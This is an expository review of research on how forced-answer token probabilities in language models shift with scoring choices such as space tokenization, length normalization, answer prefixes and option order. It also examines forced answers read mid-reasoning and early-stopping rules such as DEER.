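If a forced-answer probability measured only what a model believes about a question, it would not change when researchers changed only the scoring method. Researchers have run this check many times, mostly on multiple-choice tests and without long reasoning, because benchmark scores depend on the same kind of readout. They usually report accuracy, but a scoring change may move the probabilities without affecting accuracy. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* points out that a steady rise in the probability of the correct option adds nothing to accuracy until that option overtakes the others.

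### One space before the answer letter

*Mind the Gap* (2025) changes only how one space is tokenized. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the probabilities of the option letters. The space after the colon can be a separate token at the end of the prompt or part of the letter's token, and published studies do both. The experiment ran 15 open-weight models, from GPT Neo 2.7B to Qwen 2.5 72B, on the 14,042 MMLU questions both ways and renormalized the probabilities over the letters.

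Joining the space to the letter raised accuracy for all 15 models, significantly for 13 of them. The gains on MMLU were small, at most 2.5 points, but they changed which model came first. With a separate space, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9%. With a joined space, Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%. The largest shift on any test was 11.7 points, also for Qwen 2.5 72B. (The paper's text places it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, but its table of full results has it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.)

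Calibration changed more. The expected calibration error fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B and from 12.00 to 4.05 for GPT Neo. It rose for a few models, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, where it went from 3.91 to 4.87. The chat-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B had an error of about 20 points with either tokenization, so factors other than the placement of the space can also cause large errors.

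The direction of the result is consistent with the previous section's account of token boundaries, since a separate space forces a split that the tokenizer would not normally make. But the separate space also lets the researcher score the same letter token that appears in the list of options. Gu and colleagues avoid the split and still match the tokens by adding a space before each letter in the list. *Mind the Gap* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and found an accuracy of 63.3%, slightly below the 63.9% without the extra spaces, and a slightly higher calibration error. On this one model, at least, matching the tokens seems to matter less than avoiding the unnatural split.

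When the same model answered MMLU after reasoning step by step, joining the space raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 70.1%, which was not significant, but the calibration error still fell from 6.36 to 3.75. The space therefore still matters to someone who stops the reasoning at a probability of 0.9, although someone who only wants the top answer could ignore it here.

### Scoring the answers as text

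Option letters are single tokens of equal length. Scoring the answers themselves brings in all the choices about length and wording, and Holtzman and colleagues measured how much they matter on 13 datasets with GPT-2 and GPT-3. These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model, in percent, under three scoring rules:

| Test | Summed | Per token | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
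| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenbookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

The model and the questions are the same in each row. On OpenbookQA, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by 25 points, and the rule that scores highest there scores lowest on HellaSwag and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The prior-corrected score won or tied on 62.5% of the test sets with this model, so it was the best single choice in 2021.

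Holtzman and colleagues offer reasons for the exceptions. An older language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, and many of them are odd regardless of the preceding passage. Averaging over tokens picks up that oddness, while dividing by the prior removes it. In ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, such as ocean water evaporating and then condensing in the air. These phrases have a high prior, so correcting for the prior discards useful information. Both explanations concern how people built the tests. A reasoning trace lacks these regularities or has different ones, so there is little reason to expect the scoring rule that does best on a benchmark to be the best readout for a trace.

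Two years later, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings explained the low scores. They gave six models the question alone, the question with the answers listed as text, or the question with lettered answers, and measured the total probability of the answer choices. With lettered answers and one worked example, that total was close to 100% for every model. With two examples that listed the answer choices, competing wordings could have changed the instruction-tuned models' predictions in at most 5% of cases.

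But accuracy didn't always rise with the total. Across prompts with different numbers of examples, the rank correlation between the total and accuracy on MMLU was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both instruction-tuned. It was −0.84 for GPT-3 curie and for OPT 30B, both trained only to predict text. Those two models were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, which was also when their totals were lowest.

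Another comparison suggests that this is because the total mostly measures whether the model has understood which strings count as answers. On MMLU, showing the models the options without the question raised the total from about 0 to 67%, although the models could hardly know which option was right. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 points on average, but accuracy by 12. A high total is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked anything out.

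The prior correction always helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but when the prompt listed them, it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend giving instruction-tuned models lettered options and leaving out the correction. An open mathematical question has no options to list, so a forced completion is closer to the setting in which different wordings of the same answer compete for probability.

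### A newer test with matched models

Those experiments used models from 2023 or earlier and couldn't separate what a model knows from the wording it prefers. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tried to separate them by training their own models. One model with a billion parameters learned from English web text. A matching model learned from the same kind of text after a program had translated it into Spanish and back, which changed the phrasing but kept the facts nearly the same. With the usual summed score, the first model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag.

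The researchers then had another AI model, Claude, write up to five paraphrases of every option, and scored each option by its most probable wording. The gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the second model moved ahead by 1.3 points. Most of the apparent difference in knowledge therefore came from how the options were worded.

Paraphrasing also changes a single model's measured accuracy. When Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased only the correct answers, the first model's accuracy on ARC-Easy rose from 72.3% to 79.9%. As they acknowledge, this gives the correct answer an unfair advantage, because it alone gets several chances to score well. When they paraphrased every option, accuracy fell to 70.4%, below the original 72.3%, because some wrong options had been easy to reject only for their awkward wording.

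Larger models behave similarly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.2% on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, 72.4% with only the correct answers paraphrased, and 66.5% with all options paraphrased. Individual examples from the smaller models suggest that wording still matters at this size, even though the first and last scores nearly match. In those examples, paraphrasing turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. Such errors can cancel out in a score over a thousand questions, but not in the probability of one answer to one question.

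In one of those examples, the question is how to identify a mineral. The listed answer, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", has a log-probability of −28.9, and "Streak test" has −10.6. If the logarithms are natural, the second wording is about 90 million times as probable. The two aren't perfect synonyms, because "Streak test" is the name of the procedure, and a model could find it a likely reply to a question about minerals without connecting it to dragging anything across a tile. Two human annotators each accepted 19 of 20 randomly chosen English paraphrases, which makes gross errors unlikely but doesn't settle cases like this one.

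Janeiro and colleagues use only the highest-scoring wording of each option because they want to know whether the model knows the fact in any form. They say that summing over wordings would measure robustness to phrasing. For a belief measure, the sum is better because the maximum ignores every wording but one. The two scores differ considerably when a model might write either of two forms about equally often, though they are nearly the same when one wording is millions of times as likely as the rest.

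### Length normalization

In the same experiments, Janeiro and colleagues compared length corrections by scoring ARC-Easy in four ways, with an English model and a Spanish one trained on translations of the same documents. The English model's accuracy was 71.6% with the summed score, 66.6% per character, 65.7% per token and 61.2% with a correction for the answer's prior. Holtzman and colleagues found the same order on ARC-Easy for the three rules that both studies used, with a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. The ranking of scoring rules therefore seems to depend more on the test than on the model.

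None of the corrections removed the gap between the English and Spanish models. It was 5.3 points with the summed score, 5.9 with the per-character score, 8.0 with the per-token score and 4.4 with the prior correction. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their answers, and both scored about 33%. That test was much harder and required an exact match, so the equal scores are weaker evidence of equal knowledge than they look. Still, dividing by length widened the gap, although it was meant to remove an irrelevant difference.

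The choice of length correction matters little when the answers are about equally long. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, found no significant difference between plain and length-normalized accuracy on prompts whose answers were similar in length. Gu and colleagues report only minor differences between dividing by tokens and dividing by characters when answers are long or similar in length. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models, per-character scores often beat per-token scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but some of the fine-tuned models did better with the per-token score. Across twenty or so combinations of test and model, no length correction has proved right in general.

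*Punching Above Their Weight* also compared scoring by letter with scoring by the probability of the full answer text, using the same trained model. After training to output the correct letter, a model was consistently less accurate when scored by text than by letter. Training had taught the model to name the right option without reliably making that option's text more probable than the others, so a letter's probability cannot stand in for the probability of the answer it labels.

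### Whether the model would have written that letter

Scoring by letter also has a weakness, because it compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position of the reply, and a chat model may start with "Sure" or decline to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the option the model chose in its written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models on 414 opinion-survey questions, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order, and trained a classifier to read the replies with 99% accuracy.

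The two disagreed in as many as 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, falling to 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Refusals explain a large part of this. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the survey questions, and whatever letter was most probable at the first position, the model wasn't going to give it. But a good deal of disagreement remained among the questions the models did answer. On MMLU, where opinions rarely come up, the mismatch was 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B, the best of the six. (Even there, the smallest Llama 2 refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject.)

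Instructions helped only partly. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six. The mismatch was larger with an example of the format than with that instruction, also for five of the six. The example ended in "Answer: C", and with it the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had C as its most probable first letter about 85% of the time, up from 32%. Its written answers stayed spread over the options, so the arbitrary letter in the example had mostly affected the first-letter readout.

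*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in Gemma 7B, whose first-token and written answers did not match on 56.8% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 30.2% by first-token probability and 50.8% by written answer. This was partly because the first token was the wrong place to look for the answer. Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", and Llama 2 began with a space. Using Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second made the answers slightly more stable under small changes to the question, but they were still less stable than the written answers.

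A subtler error is to mistake an ordinary word for an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is the indefinite article but would be scored as option A.

An answer prefix prevents most of these errors, because a greeting or an article would not fit after "The final answer is (". *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the prefix helps. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right after seeing only a short note about the passage. The model had to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In a test with Qwen3-4B, the most probable next token was an option letter in 118 of 120 cases, because the model began by answering the quoted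 question. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

Renormalizing over those five numbers still produces a forecast that looks normal. Guo and colleagues tested these forecasts by calculating the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with a correct reader gets a higher forecast than one with an incorrect reader. The AUC averaged 0.49 over three Qwen3 models, about the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62, and the median total probability of the permitted numbers rose above one half in all nine models tested with this prompt. A plain "Number:" worked just as well. The prefix meant that the probabilities were read where the model was about to give a number, but it didn't make the model a good forecaster. The forecasts still had a slightly worse Brier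 score than a constant forecast of 50%.

The shares can be informative even when the total is very low. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a widely used software library that asks a model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of "True". On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million. The raw probability of "True" ranked correct answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.47. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUC to 0.86. Renormalization didn't fix the other readout, whose total was also tiny, so only comparing each readout with what the researcher wants to predict could show whether renormalization worked.

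A high total probability can also be misleading. In one test of a prompt for rating summaries, adding a space before each of the five ratings raised their total probability on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five then began with the same space token, so a first-token readout gave them identical scores.

In the forecasting experiment, the probabilities after the prefix ranked the readers' success better than the forecasts that the models wrote without a prefix, by 0.08 in AUC on average over four models. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages, but its token probabilities distinguished cases that its written answers lumped together, which is the main reason for reading probabilities. This result is evidence against concluding from the 2024 studies that the written answer is the model's real answer and the probability a poor approximation of it.

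Refusals are harder to deal with. If a model would ordinarily decline to answer, a prefix forces it to choose an option, and the resulting probability describes a choice it would not otherwise have made. This matters little for algebra, but for opinions, ethics or dangerous subjects, the researcher should at least report how often the model refuses without the prefix.

### Order, labels and templates

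Models also favour certain letters and positions, whatever the options contain. *SCOPE* (2025) found that the ChatGPT and LLaMA models it tested leaned towards the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions of a teaching exam. Some models avoided D, whereas earlier work had reported a preference for A. The design could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last position.

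Training models to reason at length hasn't eliminated the problem. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a study of how test design affects reported scores, reports that most of the reasoning models it tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored lower with shuffled options than in a control condition where the correct answer was always A. A bias towards A would produce this result by inflating scores in the control condition.

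The order of the options often seems to have little effect on a model's score over a whole benchmark. The average over the four positions in the teaching exam was very close to the result of a single run, and in *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 62.9% and 64.0% across five reshufflings of MMLU. Answers to single questions are much less stable. Wang, Hu and colleagues reordered the options several times and computed the entropy of each question's answers, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 1 bit if two answers come up equally often. For first-token answers, the average was 0.52 bits for Mistral 7B and 1.04 for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2's written answers were steadier, at 0.68 bits. Mistral's written answers were no steadier than its first-token answers, because it nearly always began its reply with the letter, which made the two almost the same.

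Several methods correct for these preferences, usually by estimating how much probability a letter gets regardless of content and removing it. These corrections can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) notes that reducing the measured bias doesn't guarantee better predictions, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every order. Stability under reordering is therefore necessary for reading the number as a belief about the options, but it doesn't show whether the belief is right.

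The template around the question can matter more than any of this. *Mind the Gap* tried several templates on Llama 3.1 8B. Putting the letters in parentheses left accuracy at about 64%, and replacing them with numbers gave 62%. Listing the options before the question instead of after it cut accuracy to 48% and raised the calibration error from 0.50 to 2.74. Holtzman and colleagues tried 15 templates for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The largest GPT-3 model averaged 72.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points between templates. The prior correction reduced the standard deviation only to 14.0 points.

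Later work on other models supports this. Janeiro and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone moved scores by up to 76 points. They also cite Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark in which changes that preserve a prompt's meaning lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 12% and reversed most of the rankings between them. The newer models are less sensitive to prompt changes than the worst cases of 2023, but a fixed prompt still can't be treated as neutral.

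### From short prompts to unfinished reasoning

All these experiments keep the question fixed, so any change in the measured probability must come from the readout. A space token or the order of a list doesn't affect which answer is correct, so a probability that changes with either one at least partly reflects the format. It is much less certain how much of this applies when a long reasoning trace is cut off partway, because almost none of the experiments tested that.

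The closest experiment to a mid-reasoning forced completion is the step-by-step condition in *Mind the Gap*, where the space before the answer letter no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. *Mind the Gap* attributes this to the letter being easy to pick once the reasoning is complete. That may well be right, but it applies to the end of a trace, where the model has often stated its answer and only has to copy it. A forced completion is most useful earlier, before the answer appears in the text. A reading taken there could be as sensitive to format as the short prompts, or the partial working could already have narrowed the choice enough to make the reading stable.

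The calibration figures from the same condition are a reason for caution. With the space joined to the letter, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9% to 70.1%, but it also raised the calibration error from 0.50 to 3.75, so the model's probabilities became a worse guide to how often it was right.

A researcher cannot simply repeat the reordering experiments on a trace, because the reasoning refers back to the options in the question, with remarks such as "so B can't be right". Swapping two options afterwards would make these remarks refer to the wrong ones. The researcher could relabel every mention, which is laborious and produces a text the model never wrote, or let the model reason again under the new order, which changes the trace along with the format. But a researcher can change the answer prefix, the placement of the space or the list of accepted wordings without altering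 the reasoning, because all three come after the cut.

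## Experiments that question the same unfinished reasoning twice

A researcher can stop a trace at one point, ask for the answer twice while changing only the answer prefix, and attribute any difference to the prefix. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, ran this experiment with two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, on competition mathematics problems from MATH500, AMC23 and AIME24. They used three random seeds for each combination of model and problem set. They saved each trace and left it unchanged. Then, at fixed intervals along the trace, as often as every 64 tokens, they appended an answer prefix to a copy of the text so far and let the model write up to 32 tokens.

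### Two wordings on the same text

One prefix opened an answer box, and the other came from CertaIndex, a published method that stops a model once several forced answers in a row agree. The two prefixes produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16% of the time in the final third. Over all 46,360 pairs of readings, their accuracy differed by only 0.9 points, so neither prefix was simply defective.

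Mo and colleagues argue that a model with a stable but mistaken belief would have given the same wrong answer to both wordings, so the early answers are products of the question. The first claim seems right, but the second goes slightly too far. Suppose a model gives "0" a probability of 0.12 and "1" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread thinly over other numbers. A prefix that makes "1" a quarter more likely would put it first, even though the model is about equally unsure after both prefixes. The 54% therefore rules out a firm early answer in many of these traces, but not a consistent state of uncertainty. Comparing the two full distributions would distinguish consistent uncertainty from answers produced by the question. So would asking twice with the same wording, which would show how much of the disagreement is random if the short answers are sampled.

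Another experiment found much less sensitivity to wording. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) uses forced answers to guide a search for solutions to the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. With three different prefixes on 100 unfinished traces from Qwen3-8B, the internal states at the forced answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 (identical directions score 1). The search was 94.4 to 94.6% accurate with each prefix. Neither result measures how often the forced answers matched, because two very similar states can still lead to different digits, and a search that tries many paths can recover from a bad reading on one of them.

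### What the early answers were

Mo and colleagues had two annotators classify 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed but were wrong, to find out what forcing an early answer returns. All the cases came from one run of the DeepSeek model on MATH500, with a limit of 3,072 tokens. The model had settled on a wrong answer in 24.6% of cases. In 56.7%, it had not converged on any answer, and the forced completion returned an intermediate quantity, a placeholder or a guess. The remaining 18.7% were artifacts of the answer format.

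In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of an angle, and the correct answer was −24/25. It answered "0" from the first reading, for 27 readings in a row, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. It then gave option letters for a stretch, although the problem had no options, before it reached −24/25 and finished correctly. In another problem, the model had to find what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. Every forced answer from token 384 to token 1,600, more than two-thirds of the trace, was "D". The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last reading.

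The letter "D" can't be a belief about a fraction. The "0" is harder to dismiss, because zero is a possible cosine. But it is also doubtful as a belief, because the model produced it before doing any work and kept producing it while the written reasoning headed toward a different answer.

The percentages depend on how the researchers collected the cases. They used a rule that required only a few matching answers, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that unconverged answers are most common under such a rule. A stricter rule, a longer token limit or a different model could give a different mix.

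### Why agreement is a poor reason to stop

To guard against an unreliable single early reading, Mo and colleagues first waited until three in a row agreed, ignoring any reply that contained a hedge such as "wait" or "but". Of 1,500 traces from the DeepSeek model on MATH500, 1,477 met this condition. The agreed answer was correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished traces. In 736 traces, the model gave the same answer three times but later abandoned it, and 84.2% of those traces still ended correctly.

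Agreement is a more reliable sign of a correct answer when the model samples several traces independently and takes a majority vote, because the other traces can outvote a mistake in one. Successive readings of a single trace share almost all their text, so if that text is misleading, all the readings will be wrong.

Requiring more matching readings before stopping makes the stops more reliable, but it quickly reduces the token savings. With a window of one reading, 60% of stops fixed an answer that the model would later have changed. With 12 matching readings, that share fell to 10.6%, and the rule still saved 32% of the tokens. The share was 7.0% with 24 readings and 7.2% with 30, where the rule saved only 8% of the tokens. Even a window of 24 would have accepted the "0" in the cosine problem.

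Most of these stops did harm. At the 12-reading window, 216 stops kept an answer that the model later changed when it was allowed to continue. In 155 of them, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In 45, it replaced one wrong answer with another, and in 16, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so stopping preserved the right answer. Some imbalance was inevitable because these traces usually ended correctly, which gave stopping early more chances to lose a right answer than to preserve one. When the researchers also counted traces that ran out of tokens as wrong, the number of right answers preserved by stopping rose from 16 to 57, still far below 155.

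To see whether a better-tuned rule would do better, Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules, varying the window, the share of readings that had to agree, the interval between readings, the minimum length of reasoning and the filters on acceptable answers. They fixed three tests in their protocol before looking at held-out data: lose at most 1 point of accuracy while saving at least 10% of tokens, lose at most 2 points while saving 20%, or lose at most 3.5 points while saving 30%. A rule also had to save tokens in at least 70 or 80% of the 18 combinations of model, problem set and seed.

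No rule passed any test. Only 40 rules kept the loss within 1 point, and the best of these saved 0.2% of tokens. The size of this failure depends on the averaging, because the protocol gives a set of eight AMC problems the same weight as 100 MATH500 problems. With every problem weighted equally, the best rule within the 1-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. The result is therefore solid evidence that no single rule worked everywhere, but weaker evidence that agreement is worthless. On the training problems, 478 rules would have passed the first test, so tuning and evaluating rules on the same problems could easily have led to a claim of success.

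### DEER reads the probability instead

One competing method passed all three tests. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced it under the name DEER. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it is about to write a word such as "Wait", which often marks the end of one line of thought.
2. The program puts an answer prefix there instead, ending in an open answer box, and the model writes a trial answer.
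3. The program takes the probability of the likeliest token at each position of the trial answer and averages these.
4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the program deletes the trial answer and the model goes on reasoning.

The first version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* reports that its method shortened reasoning by 31 to 43% on average in four DeepSeek models and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The conference version (2026) reports average cuts of 19.1 to 80.1% across eleven models and ten benchmarks, again with small gains in accuracy.

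Mo and colleagues ran a variant that submits the trial answer itself. Its only setting was the threshold, which they chose from 14 values. At the first test's operating point, it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2% of tokens. It also passed on held-out problems and on two models they had not used to choose the threshold.

DEER differs from the agreement rules both in what it reads and in where it reads it. Mo and colleagues varied these one at a time and looked for the largest saving that cost at most 1 point of accuracy:

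| What the rule reads | Where it reads | Largest saving | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | Mo and colleagues' schedule | 0.2% | 0 of 3 |
| Agreement between answers | Reasoning boundaries | 3.9% | 0 of 3 |
| Probability of the trial answer | Mo and colleagues' schedule | 13.9% | 0 of 3 |
| Probability of the trial answer | Reasoning boundaries | 28.3% | 3 of 3 |

Both changes raised the saving, but only reading the probability reduced the cost in accuracy. To save 10% of tokens, the best agreement rule lost 2.7 points on the original schedule and 3.8 at reasoning boundaries. The best probability rule gained slightly in both places. (The third row barely failed the first test. It saved tokens in 14 of the 18 combinations, or 78%, and the test required 80%.)

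A likely reason is that agreement discards the answer's probability, which distinguishes a placeholder from a conclusion. An answer that stays on top for ten readings counts as ten votes whether its probability is 0.12 or 0.99, while a probability threshold ignores the 0.12 answer. DEER also avoids one of the problems with following a fixed string through a trace, because it scores whatever answer the model writes at that moment. If the probability is split between "0.5" and "1/2", DEER lets the model keep reasoning, which wastes tokens but doesn't commit it to a wrong answer.

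The positions probably help simply because a model that is about to write "Wait" has often just reached a result, so an answer box fits the text better there than in the middle of a calculation.

A high forced-answer probability still can't be taken at face value. DEER passed Mo and colleagues' tests only with thresholds between about 0.97 and 0.995. It lost 5.9 points of accuracy at 0.95 and 11.4 at 0.90. This partly explains a less favourable result in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which applied a threshold of 0.95 after every reasoning step, for five models on five benchmarks. The first answer to pass the threshold was wrong 44% of the time, compared with 64% when the rule was three identical answers in a row. The 44% doesn't measure lost accuracy, because it includes problems that the models would have got wrong anyway. Checking after every step also gives a wrong answer more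 chances to pass than checking only at boundaries. Still, both studies found that the probability was a better signal than agreement, and that a threshold of 0.95 was too low to rely on.

### The evidence for early decisions

Other researchers have used nearly the same procedure and come to what looks like the opposite conclusion. Datta and colleagues' finding that the answer changed in only 32% of queries suggests that a model usually has its answer before it starts to reason. But the 32% is an average over four very different tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

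| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, after smoothing | Changes per trace | Brief flips per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 2.02 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 3.40 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The answer changed in about 80% of traces on numeric problems and about 2% of traces on choosing a software tool, so an average of the two rates would not represent either task.

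A brief flip is a change of answer that reverses within three sentences. Across Datta and colleagues' models, traces on multiple-choice and numeric tasks averaged about three brief flips. Random sampling of the answer can't have caused them, because the researchers recorded the most probable token for these two tasks. Datta and colleagues regard the flips as noise and smooth the trajectory by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several sentences. The headline figure appears to use the smoothed data. In the table, the answer changes in about 31% of traces after smoothing and 37% before, when tasks are weighted by their number of queries.

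Smoothing makes sense if a flip to another answer and back is a readout error, but it can't remove a placeholder that lasts. The "0" that lasted for 27 readings would remain after smoothing and look like a firm early decision.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability as well as the answer. After every sentence in traces from three models, they forced an answer with the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open answer box, and recorded a first-token probability. On MATH-500, the probabilities from gpt-oss-20b clustered near their starting and final values. In the typical trace, the largest single-sentence rise was 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came 13 to 23% of the way through the reasoning for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, depending on the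 task, and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

They then tested whether the text after the boundary affected the answer. In traces from gpt-oss-20b on the AIME 2025 problems, they changed some of the numbers by adding or subtracting up to 5, then forced the model to answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. When they changed 50%, the figures were 72% and 27%.

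The two conditions differ in more than which text was corrupted. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the later text, they left the earlier text intact, so the model could still read the working that had led to the answer. When they corrupted the earlier text, they deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no clean copy to use. A fairer comparison would corrupt the earlier numbers and keep the later text. If the answer then stayed the same, much of the difference between the conditions would come from how many intact statements of the result remained. In the 50% condition, corrupting the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text also has some effect.

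Two simpler experiments count how many correct answers a model keeps when its reasoning is cut short. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, used the same DeepSeek model as Mo and colleagues on MATH-500. Of the problems it solved with full reasoning, it still solved over 90% with the first three-quarters of the trace, about 75% with the first half and nearly 50% with the first quarter. Yang and colleagues found that a larger DeepSeek model, given 20% of its reasoning steps, kept 60.8% of its correct answers on MATH-500 but 35.1% on GPQA.

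Han and colleagues take their result as a sign that models gather most of the information they need early. The same numbers also mean that, a quarter of the way through its reasoning, the model could not yet give about half of the answers it would eventually get right. Mo and colleagues' finding that early answers are often wrong is consistent with this, although the papers' titles suggest more disagreement.

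### Task, format, position and selection

The type of question explains much of the disagreement. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) measured what fraction of a trace a model needed before its forced answer stopped changing. The most common fraction was near zero for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, about 0.8 for two sets of mathematics problems, and about 0.9 for GPQA and AIME. A model can immediately state a fact it remembers, but usually not an answer it has to calculate. Datta and colleagues' data show the same contrast in accuracy. When they stopped Qwen3-4B at random and so early that it skipped 99% of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 15 points on multiple-choice questions and by 60 on numeric ones.

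These losses suggest that many early multiple-choice answers are real answers rather than placeholders. Boppana and colleagues also found that when forced answers and activation probes disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's multiple-choice traces, the forced answers were right more often. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that when the answer forced without reasoning was wrong, the right answer was usually not among the candidates. More reasoning mostly increased the probability of a candidate that was already the most probable.

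Option letters also make answers look more stable. A letter chosen at random from four has a 25% chance of matching the final answer, and if the model favours that letter throughout, the trajectory shows no change. A placeholder such as "0" seldom matches the final answer to a numeric problem, so the trajectory usually changes at some point. But format can't explain everything. Datta and colleagues found that the answer never changed in 35.5% of traces on GPQA Diamond, against 58.6% on their easier multiple-choice set. Both sets use option letters, and their questions differ mainly in difficulty. Stability doesn't imply knowledge either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, the answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, but accuracy was 5.2%.

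Recording only one token can hide a change in a numeric answer. Datta and colleagues kept only problems whose correct answer is a single token and recorded the most likely next token at each cut. In an example from Scalena and colleagues' appendix, Qwen3-14B's tokenizer gives 49, 420 and 406 the same first token, "4". If a model with this tokenizer moved from a guess of 42 to a final answer of 4, Datta and colleagues' method would record no change. The true share of numeric traces in which the answer changed may therefore be higher than 80%.

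Much of the remaining conflict arises because the results come from different parts of the trace. Mo and colleagues' 54% comes from the first tenth, while Scalena and colleagues' boundary usually comes later. By the final third, the answers from Mo and colleagues' two wordings mostly agree. A trace for a mathematics problem plausibly begins with a period of placeholders, followed by a sentence that supplies the answer and then checking that rarely changes it.

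Datta and colleagues' measure also depends on hindsight, because it counts the tokens written after the last change of answer, and the last change can be identified only once the trace is finished. A program monitoring the model in real time can detect only that an answer has held for a while, which is also true during a long run of "0". In Mo and colleagues' data, the answer was correct in 90.4% of cases when the last five readings of a finished trace agreed, compared with 50.5% at the first agreement. So a great deal of reasoning may change nothing even if no agreement rule can safely cut it off.

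A medical study suggests that the measurement method alone doesn't determine when an answer's probability rises. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) planted misleading cues in questions and tracked the probability of the wrong answer through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's reasoning traces. The probability typically reached 0.5 about 35% of the way through when the cue was false evidence, and about 72% of the way through when the cue only named an answer. Both conditions used the same measurement method, so the method alone can't explain the difference. Models may commit to any answer late, so without comparable traces free of misleading cues, it is unclear how much of the later rise is specific to the cue.

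Scalena and colleagues analysed only traces in which reasoning clearly helped. They dropped a trace if the model was already correct without reasoning, or if reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes many of the traces that support Datta and colleagues' claim, those in which the first answer was right and never changed. It also removes traces that end in a wrong answer, including any in which the model abandoned a right one. The finding that later text rarely matters therefore applies to successful reasoning. However, the filters don't create the sudden jump, because a trace in which the probability rose gradually by 0.5 over twenty sentences would also have passed.

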